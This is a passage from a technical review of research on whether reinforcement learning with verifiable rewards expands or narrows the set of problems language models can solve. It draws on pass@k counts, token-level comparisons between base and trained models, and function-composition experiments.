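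Part of their bound shrinks only as the number of training samples rises, not as the budget grows. This part covers cases about which the training data contained no information. This agrees with the pretraining bound of Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, where the correct responses to unseen prompts can have a likelihood of V^(−N).

A good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for *best-of-M* sampling, which draws M responses from a fixed model and keeps the best. Chen and colleagues don't claim the same for reinforcement learning, and write that "it is not clear what the minimal conditions required for RL are". They also note that a weaker condition is enough for best-of-M when only the final answer counts. The base model must then give the right answer enough total probability across all lines of reasoning that lead to it. Reinforcement learning might need even less, because it updates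 the model between attempts and can apply what it learns on one prompt to another.

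## Counting which questions a model can solve before and after training

Theory doesn't determine how often training enables a real model to solve new questions or stops it from solving old ones. Researchers study this by sampling many responses to the same questions before and after reinforcement learning, then counting the questions with at least one correct response. In most published counts, more questions are solved only before training than only after it, but the result can change with the number of samples and the model's earlier training.

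### Base models that catch up

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics, they chose models that had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, mostly Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version at k = 128.

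An average can hide changes in opposite directions on different questions, so Yue and colleagues also listed which questions each model solved. On the 30 questions of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model missed.

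Longer training made the losses worse. In a run on competition problems, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 64.3%, so the model was losing rare successes even on questions it was trained on. With a KL penalty (λ = 0.001), pass@1 was about the same as without it, but pass@128 was much lower.

The trained models sometimes did better than the base model. On MATH500, models trained with six different algorithms scored between 96.4% and 97.4% at k = 256, against 96.2% for the base model. One percentage point is only five questions on this benchmark, and the GRPO-trained model scored slightly below the base model by the end of a run three times as long.

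Yue and colleagues also tested whether the trained model's solutions were unusual for the base model. They measured *perplexity*, e raised to the average negative log-probability per token. The trained model's responses had low perplexity under the base model, similar to that of the base model's own more typical responses. This is weak evidence that the base model would have found the same solutions, partly because the test covered only two problems and partly because averaging over tokens can hide a rare step. In a 1,000-token response, one decisive token with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%.

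In *ProRL* (prolonged reinforcement learning, 2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that enough training expands what a model can solve. They suspected that earlier experiments had stayed within one domain, such as mathematics, and had stopped before the models could explore properly. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that the ProRL team found new reasoning patterns after training but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k. Four of the eight ProRL authors later worked with Wu on *The Invisible Leash*, which uses ProRL as its main test case.

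### Kept, gained, lost and never solved

Wu and colleagues give the base model and the trained model the same questions and the same number of attempts. A question is *kept* if both models solve it at least once, *gained* if only the trained model does, *lost* if only the base model does, and *never solved* if neither does. Most models had 4,096 or 8,192 attempts per question in mathematics and 1,024 or 2,048 in other subjects. Some puzzle tasks allowed up to 16,384 attempts.

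The groups contain questions rather than the individual responses used in the February definitions, because long responses almost never repeat. ProRL's base model generated about 10,400 tokens per response on mathematics. If the groups contained responses, nearly every correct sample from the base model would count as "lost" and nearly every one from the trained model as "gained", even if the two models were identical.

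| Trained model | Kept | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B (256 attempts, mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |
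| OVR-7B (questions about images) | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 |

ProRL-1.5B-v2 kept 93% of the questions its base model could solve, gained 48 and lost 175. Losses exceed gains for all eight models.

Some of these changes are due to chance. Suppose a question's correct mass is one in 8,192 both before and after training. Each model then has a 63% chance of solving it within 8,192 attempts, so the question will count as gained 23% of the time and as lost another 23%.

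Such accidents produce gains and losses equally often. If chance alone explained the 223 changed questions for ProRL-1.5B-v2, the number of losses would very likely fall between 97 and 126, but it was 175. The evidence for a net loss is strong for ProRL and Skywork and fairly strong for AceReason, but weak for Phi-4, OLMo and OVR, whose splits are all within the range that chance could produce.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example responses, had the opposite effect. Wu and colleagues compared two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one trained with SFT and one with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, giving each 256 attempts per question. On five mathematics benchmarks combined, SFT gained 97 questions and lost 46, while DAPO gained 45 and lost 110. On the sixth, AIME 2024, SFT gained as many questions as it lost, and DAPO had a net gain of one. DAPO was still better with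 a single attempt. On MATH500, it scored 85.0% with one attempt, compared with 78.2% for SFT, but with 256 attempts it scored 95.2%, compared with 99.0% for SFT.

One plausible reason is that SFT examples can include solutions the model would hardly ever sample. Yue and colleagues found a similar advantage for distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger one. But these experiments compare complete training recipes, so they don't isolate the cause.

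The count also depends on when training stops. In a DAPO run on ProRL's base model, the 30-step checkpoint had gained 13 questions and lost 22 on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. By step 300, the model had gained 5 and lost 61. On AIME 2025 and Minerva, gains exceeded losses at some checkpoints, but both benchmarks ended with a net loss.

### How the verdict changes with the number of samples

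The totals in the table leave out Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles that includes some of ProRL's clearest gains. ProRL also trained on Reasoning Gym data, so these results say more about what training can do on practised kinds of task than about transfer to new ones. Three of the tasks give three different verdicts:

| Samples k | Dice: base | Dice: ProRL | Boxnet: base | Boxnet: ProRL | Family relationships: base | Family relationships: ProRL |
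|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 18% | 2.4% | 9.7% | 14% | 84% |
| 32 | 10% | 100% | 13.1% | 25.8% | 78% | 86% |
| 1,024 | 48% | 100% | 25.3% | 36.6% | 100% | 88% |
| 8,192 | 100% | 100% | 33.2% | 47.5% | not run | not run |
| 16,384 | not run | not run | 34.5% | 49.2% | not run | not run |

On the dice task, the base model scores 0 at k = 1. With 1,024 samples, training seems to have made about half the questions newly solvable. With 8,192 samples, the base model solves all of them, so every question counts as kept.

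Questions counted as "kept" can still show a very large change in success rate. The base model solved 54% of the dice questions with 2,048 samples, which suggests a typical correct mass of roughly 0.0004. ProRL's success rate of 18% on a single attempt is several hundred times higher. For a user who samples once or twice, the model has in practice gained an ability, even though the questions were within the base model's threshold support at the largest budget.

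Boxnet requires the answer as a structured list in a fixed format. ProRL leads at every budget, and its lead grows from 7 points at k = 1 to about 15 at k = 16,384. This is better evidence of expansion than the dice result, especially since Wu and colleagues repaired many formatting errors in the base model's answers before checking them. But both curves are still rising, and with more samples the base model might solve some of the questions that only ProRL has solved so far.

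On family relationships, ProRL is far ahead of the base model at k = 1, level with it at k = 64 and behind it at k = 1,024. Nearly all of ProRL's successes come within the first few attempts, so it apparently solves most of the questions reliably and almost never solves the rest.

When a model solves a question only after training, the base model's probability of answering it correctly was probably below the detection limit, but not necessarily zero. For example, *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) cut off failed responses from Qwen3-4B partway through and sampled new continuations. Of 76 prefixes with no success in the first eight continuations, 28 had at least one by the 64th.

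A gained question also doesn't show that the model learned a new method. Training may have made several familiar steps succeed together, or raised the probability of a correct response from just below the limit to just above it. The model may also use a new method on a kept question, but the count would miss this because it records only whether some response passed the check.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

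A larger budget also gives a model more chances to be right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a uniform random guess is right one time in a thousand, and 8,192 guesses would almost certainly include the right answer. Models don't guess uniformly, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that even rare false acceptances can affect the counts at large budgets. Luck probably helps the base model more, because its answers are more varied.

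Yue and colleagues checked by hand whether correct answers were lucky guesses. They took the GSM8K questions (grade-school word problems) that a model solved less than 5% of the time and read every response with the right answer. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, they first removed questions that the model could occasionally answer without reasoning. Among the hardest remaining questions, the base model had a valid solution for five of six, not counting one ambiguous case, and the trained model for four of six.

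The samples are small, but they suggest that guessing doesn't explain most of the base models' rare successes. The programming results also suggest this, because the base models overtook the trained ones there too, and passing a full set of tests by luck is nearly impossible.

Wen and colleagues found a much larger effect with a stricter measure, *CoT-Pass@K*, which counts a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the model's written reasoning, are correct. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-32B, using an 8-billion-parameter model to judge each response several times. The base model caught up under ordinary pass@k as k grew, but under CoT-Pass@K, DAPO-32B stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. DAPO-32B showed no improvement on Minerva, and the difference on MATH500 was small.

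For this pair of models, faulty reasoning seems to account for much of the base model's catch-up at large k on AIME. This result depends on the judge, although Wen and colleagues checked some of its decisions by hand. DAPO-32B's responses are over three times as long as the base model's, so a judge that wrongly marks short arguments as incomplete would favour DAPO-32B. A lead at k = 1,024 can also disappear at k = 8,192, as it does in the dice task.

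Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning. Suppose valid reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α and faulty reasoning with a lower probability β. Valid reasoning then receives above-average rewards, so the updates favour it. This advantage disappears when α and β are equal, which can happen on easy questions. In their training run, the model eventually answered most of the easier questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those responses still contained flawed reasoning. Once all sampled answers to a question are right, they receive the same reward, so GRPO can no longer favour the ones with valid reasoning.

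### Reinforcement learning straight after pretraining

ProRL, AceReason and Skywork started from models already trained to imitate the responses of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) argue that such earlier SFT causes the narrowing. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints along the way. From each checkpoint, they ran reinforcement learning directly, SFT alone, or SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

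On GSM8K, applying reinforcement learning directly to a model pretrained on only 4 billion tokens raised pass@1 from about 2% to about 18%, and also raised pass@32. When SFT came first, as is usual, it raised pass@32, and the reinforcement learning that followed raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues suggest that SFT had already shown the model solutions to the training questions, so reinforcement learning refined those solutions instead of producing new ones.

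The experiment separates the two training orders well, but it gives little information about rare successes because k never exceeds 32. Thirty-two failures on a question show only that the model's chance of a correct response is probably below 9%. At k = 32 on the dice task, ProRL would seem to have gained the ability to solve 90% of the questions, but its base model can solve all of those with more samples.

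The expansion was also less general than it appears from the headline result. Direct reinforcement learning worked less well on harder, competition-style problems. Some runs from early checkpoints failed to improve, and the reported averages exclude them. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to pretraining increased the gains on the harder problems far more than making the model four times larger did.

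Earlier SFT can't explain every loss, either. Yue and colleagues' mathematics models and the DAPO version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and they still fell behind their base models at large k.

*Ring-Zero* (2026), which applied reinforcement learning directly to a trillion-parameter base model, offers a way to reconcile these results. Pass@1,024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. A single run can therefore expand what the model solves at first and mainly make it more reliable later. Part of the early rise may come from the model learning the required answer format, which was also part of the reward.

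*Ring-Zero* nevertheless calls the knowledge from pretraining a "rigid upper bound". The plateau doesn't establish that, because training can also stall when the remaining questions provide no training signal. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this happens in GRPO whenever every response in a group fails, because no response then scores above or below the group's average.

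Across five starting models, ordinary RLVR lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points. Cai and colleagues then added a short round of SFT before reinforcement learning, using a teacher's solutions to about 20 questions at or just beyond the model's limit. After three such rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points above the base models'. The limit at 256 samples can therefore move, but the model had help finding its first successes, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning can cross the limit alone.

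### More varied tokens, fewer answers

Wu and colleagues also measured how varied the responses were, using 32 responses to each mathematics question. ProRL followed the same pattern as DAPO-32B. Its token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52, while the entropy of its final answers (answer entropy) fell from 1.30 to 0.66, equivalent to a drop from about 3.7 equally common answers to about 1.9.

Token entropy and answer entropy can move in opposite directions because many token choices don't affect the answer. If a model goes from picking evenly among four phrasings of one solution to picking evenly between two methods that give different answers, its entropy at that choice falls from 1.386 to 0.693 nats, while its answer entropy rises from zero to 0.693.

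Two other trained models, Skywork-OR1-7B and AceReason-Nemotron-7B, have lower token entropy and lower answer entropy than the base model they share. Skywork has the lower token entropy of the two (0.16 against 0.23) but the higher answer entropy (0.54 against 0.50). Token entropy alone is therefore a poor guide to how many different answers a model still produces.

Producing fewer different answers helps when the model settles on the right one, and ProRL's average accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%. It hurts on questions where the model settles on a wrong answer, and adding randomness afterwards doesn't fully undo this. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's sampling temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still solved more questions at large k.

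## Comparing next-token probabilities before and after training

Researchers can measure the effect of training on whole responses by counting solved questions. To find which tokens are responsible, they give the base model and the trained model the same text and compare their next-token probabilities at every position. The two models' predictions agree at almost every position. Where they differ, the trained model's top choice is usually a token that was already among the base model's top few candidates. But a small share of these choices can account for most of the gain in accuracy, and the base model would rarely make all of them in one response.

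### Most positions hardly change

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares Qwen2.5-32B with two models trained from it. One used DAPO, and the other, SimpleRL, used GRPO with tighter constraints on the updates. The trained model first writes a response. At each position, both models then receive the same prefix, and the researchers compute the *Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence* between their next-token distributions:

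JS = ½ KL(q ‖ m) + ½ KL(π ‖ m), where m = (q + π)/2

The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and log 2, or about 0.693, when they have no token in common. Unlike the KL divergence, it stays finite when only one model assigns zero probability to a token. If the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the trained model gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is about 0.13.

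On AIME 2024, the divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. The average divergence was highest near the start of a response and rose slightly again near the end, where the model formats its answer.

The researchers sampled with a top-p of 0.7 and computed the divergence after truncation, which hides some changes. If training raises a token's probability from 0.72 to 0.99, truncation leaves only that token both before and after training, so the divergence is zero. Twenty such changes would make a response almost 600 times as likely under the full distributions. But the divergence was also near zero at most positions when the researchers estimated the full distributions, so truncation doesn't explain why so few positions change.

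Positions with a divergence above 0.1 show which tokens training favoured. At about 30% of them, the base and trained models had the same top choice and differed only in the probability they gave it. Across all positions above 0.1, the trained model's top choice was among the base model's top three over 80% of the time for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. The base model gave a probability below 0.01 to about 5% of DAPO's top choices at these positions and to almost none of SimpleRL's.

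*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Training changed the ranking at only 1.0–4.1% of positions, and the promoted token had an average rank of about 2 under the base model. The base model's entropy was 5 to 12 times higher at these positions than elsewhere, so most changes occurred where the base model was uncertain. DAPO is a partial exception because it also overrode some of the base model's confident predictions.

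When the Qwen team trained Qwen2.5-32B to imitate 42,000 example responses, many more positions changed than with reinforcement learning, and the model more often promoted tokens from outside the base model's top three.

### Swapping tokens between the two models

A changed probability may have no effect on the answer. To test whether the divergent positions matter, the researchers let the two models write a response together:

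1. Both models compute their next-token distributions for the current prefix.
2. If the JS divergence is at or below a threshold, the base model supplies the next token.
3. If the divergence is above the threshold, the trained model supplies it.
4. The token joins the prefix, and both models continue from the new text.

In the reverse experiment, the trained model writes most of the response and the base model supplies tokens at the divergent positions. The thresholds for the Qwen models ranged from 0.03 to 0.1. The table shows about how many swaps it took to reach the other model's accuracy, counting only swaps that changed the token.

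| Test and trained model | Main writer | Tokens swapped | Share of response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Base | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Trained | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Base | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Trained | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Base | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% | over 14% |
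| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Trained | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Base | 230 | 6.5% | 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Trained | 181 | 9.9% | 32% | under 4.5% |

With SimpleRL on AIME 2024, replacing 38 tokens per response with the trained model's tokens raised the base model's accuracy from 8.2% to about 25%, the trained model's level. Putting 29 base-model tokens into the trained model's responses removed the whole gain.

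Some recovery is built into the method, since with a threshold of zero it would reproduce the trained model exactly. It is surprising, though, that so few swaps are needed. The paper's appendix bounds how far the mixed responses can differ from the trained model's, but the bound grows with every unswapped token. With a threshold of 0.03 and 900 unswapped tokens, the bound is 27, which is uninformative because the JS divergence can never exceed 0.693. The evidence that the unswapped tokens matter little is therefore the measured accuracy.

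The researchers also stopped swapping after a fixed number of tokens and let the main model finish the response alone. Accuracy changed gradually as they allowed more swaps, so the gain doesn't depend on a single token or on making every swap.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found much the same with a simpler rule, which uses the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differ. On 120 AIME problems, the rule raised the base model's pass@1 from 10.00% to 18.44%, compared with 19.32% for the trained model. It recovered 90.5% of the gain from training while taking only about 4.0% of tokens from the trained model. The mixed responses averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the base model's 3,248, so a substituted token often changes much of what the base model writes afterwards.

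*Sparse but Critical* reports that many swaps exchange words that a human reader would find equally good, although the models still continue differently after them. A swapped token should therefore not always be read as a step of reasoning.

### Likely tokens can still make a rare response

The swap results show how a trained model can stay within the base model's token-level support and still write responses that the base model almost never would. Suppose the base model gives each of SimpleRL's 38 choices a probability of 0.3, and the trained model gives each 0.9. The base model would often make any one of these choices, but it would make all 38 with probability 0.3³⁸, or about 10⁻²⁰. The trained model would make all 38 about 2% of the time.

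The base model solved 8% of AIME 2024 attempts without any help, so its average chance of a correct answer is far higher than 10⁻²⁰, and other choices must also work, at least on some questions. The swap scores are averages over all questions, so they don't show whether the borrowed tokens let the model solve questions it otherwise couldn't or raised its success rate on questions it already solved occasionally.

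The swaps also don't show that the base model could find these responses on its own. The trained model determined both the positions and the replacement tokens. Even two options at each of 38 positions would give 2³⁸, or about 270 billion, combinations to search.

The full title of *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* describes reinforcement learning as "Sparse Policy Selection, Not Capability Learning". The measurements support "sparse policy selection", but they don't rule out capability learning. If a model could perform every operation in a task but almost never chained them correctly, learning to chain them would produce the same pattern, with few positions changing and the new choices already among the top candidates before training.

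Even the token-level claim is less secure for DAPO than for SimpleRL. In the swap experiment on AIME 2024, about 410 positions per DAPO response exceeded the threshold. If 5% of the trained model's top choices at these positions have a base probability below 0.01, each response contains about 20 such choices. This estimate is rough because the 5% comes from text that the trained model wrote alone, and with a slightly higher threshold. Still, it suggests that a typical DAPO response leaves the base model's token-level threshold support at δ = 0.01. The researchers acknowledge that these rare promotions of unlikely tokens may matter for accuracy. SimpleRL made almost none, so its rise from 8% to 25% is better evidence that reordering likely tokens can be enough to improve accuracy.

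### Solutions lost at the first operation

The same multiplication also means that if training makes one early choice very unlikely, every response that begins with it becomes rare, however likely the later tokens remain. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) studies this with Countdown, a game in which the player combines three or four numbers, using each once, to reach a target. A program can list every solution, including those the model never writes.

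With the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, both 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and 4 × 9 − 5 − 7 are correct. Zhou and Li put them in the same *entrance family* because both start with "4 ×". The chance of solving a problem through family b is then a product of two factors:

P(solve through b) = P(start with b) × P(finish correctly | b)

Qwen2.5-3B was trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a second network to estimate future reward. Between steps 50 and 275, pass@1 rose from 5% to 29%, but the share of all solutions the model found in 320 samples fell from 34% to 11%. On the 58 problems it solved at both steps, this share also fell, from 56% to 29%.

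The base model found only 10% of the solutions, largely because fewer than 3% of its responses had a valid format. The final model found slightly more. It lost solutions only relative to an early stage of reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows how RLVR can suppress solutions, but not that the final model found fewer solutions than the base model.

To find where in a solution the probability fell, Zhou and Li used the model at training steps 25 and 275 to score 1,530 solutions written by a program. They split each solution at the first arithmetic operator. Between the two steps, the average log-probability fell by 4.50 nats per token before the operator and by 0.28 after it. The largest drop was at the first number, which helps select the family. A second run with GRPO showed the same pattern on 232 solutions, with drops of 8.08 and 0.71 nats per token.

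The per-token figures exaggerate the contrast, because the opening has only about two tokens and the rest about eleven. In total, the opening lost 8.5 nats and the rest lost 3.1. In geometric average, the opening became about 5,000 times less likely and the rest about 21 times. The opening still accounts for nearly three quarters of the loss in log-probability. Some of this loss may reflect the program's wording rather than its choice of numbers.

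The likelihoods don't show whether the model could still finish a solution it no longer starts. Zhou and Li tested this on problems that the model had solved at step 50 but never at step 275. Of these 33 problems, 32 had a failed attempt they could use. They cut the attempt off at a point where the model could try again, added the first number and operator of a valid solution, and let the model continue.

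| Text added to the failed attempt | Correct solution in the chosen family | Any correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| Opening that can lead to a solution | 17.6% | 22.7% |
| Opening that cannot | 0% | 6.9% |
| No opening | 0% | 11.7% |

Given a valid opening, the model completed a correct solution in the chosen family 17.6% of the time. Picking the remaining operations at random would succeed about 4.4% of the time, so the model was doing more than guessing.

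However, the opening explains only part of the recovery. When the model tried again without the opening, it produced a correct solution 11.7% of the time, and adding the opening about doubled this rate. In ordinary sampling, the model at step 275 produced no readable answer to any of the 33 problems, so formatting probably caused part of the original failure.

The evidence is clearer for 28 families, each of which the model started at least 5% of the time at step 50 but in none of 320 samples at step 275. When Zhou and Li supplied the opening, the final model finished correctly 52.9% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the model at step 50. The final model could still carry out the steps after the opening, although it had stopped producing the opening itself.

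Suppose training cuts the probability of such an opening from 5% to 0.01%, and the model still finishes correctly half the time after that opening. This one early change makes every solution in the family 500 times rarer, and the chance of finding one of them in 320 samples falls from nearly 100% to 1.6%.

Recovery was much weaker for other families. On a larger set of problems, the final model never started 276 families. When given the opening, it finished only 8.7% correctly. On four-number problems from the original set, which leave more work after the opening, the rate was 4.9%, compared with 1.3% for random choices. So giving the model the opening is enough to recover some missing solutions, but others also depend on later steps that it seldom gets right.

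Zhou and Li found a related effect when they compared a base model directly with its trained version on ordinary mathematics. They selected first calculations that the base model used but that never appeared in 64 samples from the trained model. When given one of these calculations, the trained model reached a correct solution 85.0% of the time on GSM8K and 71.3% on MATH500.

### Why the top-ranked token gains most

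*Beyond the Sampled Token* found that rewards mostly reinforce the tokens that the model already samples most often. This can make a good option disappear. But frequency alone doesn't determine the outcome, because rewarding one token also lowers the scores of the others. If all options succeed equally often and each has its own score, the two effects cancel on average.

Zhou and Li give a more complete formula for openings, which also applies to tokens with separate scores. The expected push on the score of option v is proportional to

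p_v × (μ_v − μ̄)

where p_v is the option's probability, μ_v is its success rate and μ̄ is the model's average success rate. Three options illustrate the problem:

| Option | Probability | Success rate | Expected push |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 60% | +0.075 |
| B | 0.05 | 90% | +0.021 |
| C | 0.35 | 20% | −0.096 |

B succeeds most often, but A's score rises more than three times as fast because the model samples A twelve times as often. With exact averages and unlimited training, B would eventually become the most likely choice. In practice, training may end before then, or B may become so rare that no sample includes it.

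Training can come to favor one of several equally good options by chance. If the model happens to succeed more often with one of them, that option becomes more likely and appears in more of the later samples, and the reward does not restore the balance. *Beyond the Sampled Token* illustrates this with a small decision tree in which six sequences of three choices earn the full reward. After training with GRPO, the model produced only one of the six.

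Penalties don't reliably correct this, because the probability they free goes mostly to tokens that are already likely.

Concentration at one position also reduces what the model can learn there later. If K responses reach the same prefix, the expected number of different next tokens they try is

Σ_v [1 − (1 − p_v)^K]

If three possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a group of eight responses contains 2.8 different tokens on average at that position. If the probabilities are 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005, the average falls to 1.15, and most groups contain no alternative to compare with the top choice.

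The researchers tracked token probabilities during training on Llama3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Under GRPO, the sampled token was increasingly often the top-ranked one. Training on correct responses alone strengthened this trend, and training on wrong responses alone slowed it but didn't stop it.

CaSP changes the update to counteract this trend. It shares part of each reward among the top few candidates and penalizes the top candidate more heavily when the response is wrong. It does this only where the model is uncertain. On six mathematics benchmarks with Qwen2.5-32B, GRPO raised pass@1 from 29.4% to 46.5% but lowered pass@128 from 75.9% to 71.6%. CaSP reached 49.0% on pass@1 and 76.5% on pass@128. This suggests that much of GRPO's loss at large k comes from its update rule and isn't a necessary result of higher accuracy. But CaSP can't directly raise the probability of a useful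 token that ranks below the top few.

### Why the reward's sign predicts token changes poorly

GRPO gives every token in a response the same weight, positive if the response did better than its group's average and negative if it did worse. A positive weight is meant to make the tokens more likely, and a negative weight less likely. In *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) computed the log-probability of every token in a batch before and after a single update. Nearly half of the tokens moved in the opposite direction to their response's weight. The shares of tokens that rose and fell were similar in correct and wrong responses, as were the sizes of the changes.

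The reason is that all tokens share the model's parameters. For a small update, the change for token j is approximately

Δ log p_j ≈ (η/N) × Σ_k A_k × K(j, k)

Here η is the step size, N is the number of tokens in the batch, A_k is the weight of the response containing token k, and K is the tangent kernel from the support-preservation section. A token's own reward contributes only one term to the sum. The bound on token growth in that section left out the terms from other prefixes.

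Cheng and colleagues approximate the kernel using only the model's last layer. The kernel is then the product of two terms: the similarity between the model's internal states at the two positions, and a factor that depends on the predicted probabilities. This factor is usually small for different tokens. For two occurrences of the same token, it is approximately (1 − p_j)(1 − p_k), where p_j and p_k are the probabilities the model gave each occurrence. If both probabilities are 0.3, the factor is 0.49, but if both are 0.99, it is 0.0001. Tokens therefore influence each other mainly when they are the same token and the model gave neither occurrence a probability close to 1.

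The researchers tested this by leaving selected tokens out of the update. When they removed uncertain occurrences of the same token, the token under study was less likely than after the full update in 75% of cases. When they removed random tokens, this happened in about 50% of cases, the rate expected by chance.

This sharing lets GRPO distinguish useful tokens from harmless ones even though it rewards only whole responses. Suppose two correct responses have weight +1 and two wrong ones have weight −1. If "therefore" appears equally often in all four, in similar contexts, the updates to its probability roughly cancel. If a word appears only in the correct responses, no negative updates offset the positive ones. A useful step in a wrong response can gain probability if the same step often appears in correct ones.

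Cheng and colleagues tested whether the tokens that had become more likely were more useful by sampling 256 continuations with a given token in place and 256 from just before it. These tokens improved the chance of a correct answer more than tokens that had become less likely did. This held for tokens from both correct and wrong responses. When they trained on correct responses alone, most of the reversals disappeared, and more of the reinforcement went to formatting.

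The last-layer approximation predicted the direction of the full update for only about 70% of individual tokens. The cancellation seems to work best among responses to the same question. Keeping those responses in the same update, and balancing correct and wrong ones, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 37.8% to 45.0%. Much of that gain came from preventing a training collapse, and Qwen3-4B improved by only 1.7 points.

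## Composing string functions: from f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))

Token swaps can show which choices training changed, but not whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to chain steps it already knows. To test this, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025; published at ICLR 2026), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a language model 25 small text operations one at a time, then used reinforcement learning to train it on pairs of them. The model also became much better at chains of three, four and five operations, which it had never practiced. Yuan and colleagues call this ability to chain a new skill. In similar experiments by other groups, most models learned little or no chaining from reinforcement learning unless they had first seen some chained examples.

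### Functions with meaningless names

Each operation is a short Python function that turns one string into another, for example by removing the vowels. The functions have meaningless names like `func_2`, so the model has to learn what each one does during the experiment.

In the first stage, Yuan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a function's definition and a string of 3 to 10 characters, and asked for the result. They kept the correct responses, deleted the definitions from the prompts, and trained the model to give the same responses without them. Training a model on its own correct responses is called *rejection fine-tuning*. The roughly 116,000 examples covered all 25 functions, each involving only one. The resulting model is the base model for the reinforcement learning that follows.

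In the second stage, the prompts showed only the function names. The model wrote 16 responses to each problem, and each response earned a reward of 1 if its final string was right and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty. The researchers split the functions into two groups, trained the model on one and tested it on chains from the other, so even the pairs of functions in the test were new to the model.

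One test problem asks for the value of `func_10(func_14(func_2("htoek")))`. The solution works from the inside out:

| Step | Result | Covered in the first stage? |
|---|---|---|
| `func_2` removes the vowels from "htoek" | htk | Yes, as a single function |
| `func_14` doubles each letter | hhttkk | Yes, as a single function |
| `func_10` makes letters alternately lower and upper case | hHtTkK | Yes, as a single function |
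| Start with the innermost function, pass each result on, and answer only after the last function | hHtTkK | No |

The base model alternated the case of the original string, answered "hToEk" and stopped. After reinforcement learning on pairs, the model first applied `func_14` to the original string by mistake, then started again and found the right answer.

### Practice on single functions and on pairs

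The researchers compared reinforcement learning on single functions with reinforcement learning on pairs of functions. The table gives approximate single-attempt accuracy on chains of held-out functions.

| Functions in the chain | Trained on single functions | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | under 25% | 64% |
| 3 | near zero | 27% |
| 4 | near zero | 15% |
| 5 | near zero | 4–6% |
| 6 | near zero | 2% at most |

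Before reinforcement learning, the model solved about 5% of three-function problems and 1% of four-function problems. Training on an equal mix of single functions and pairs worked about as well as training on pairs alone.

The model trained on single functions got about 90% of single-function problems right. If chaining required only applying each function correctly, it would have solved about 81% of pairs and 73% of triples. Some functions lengthen the string, so later steps can be harder than anything in the first stage, but that explains only part of the shortfall. A second language model sorted the errors on three-function problems. More than half of the base model's responses ignored the nesting, and over a third misread it. After training on pairs, no response ignored the nesting, and most of the remaining errors came from getting a single function wrong.

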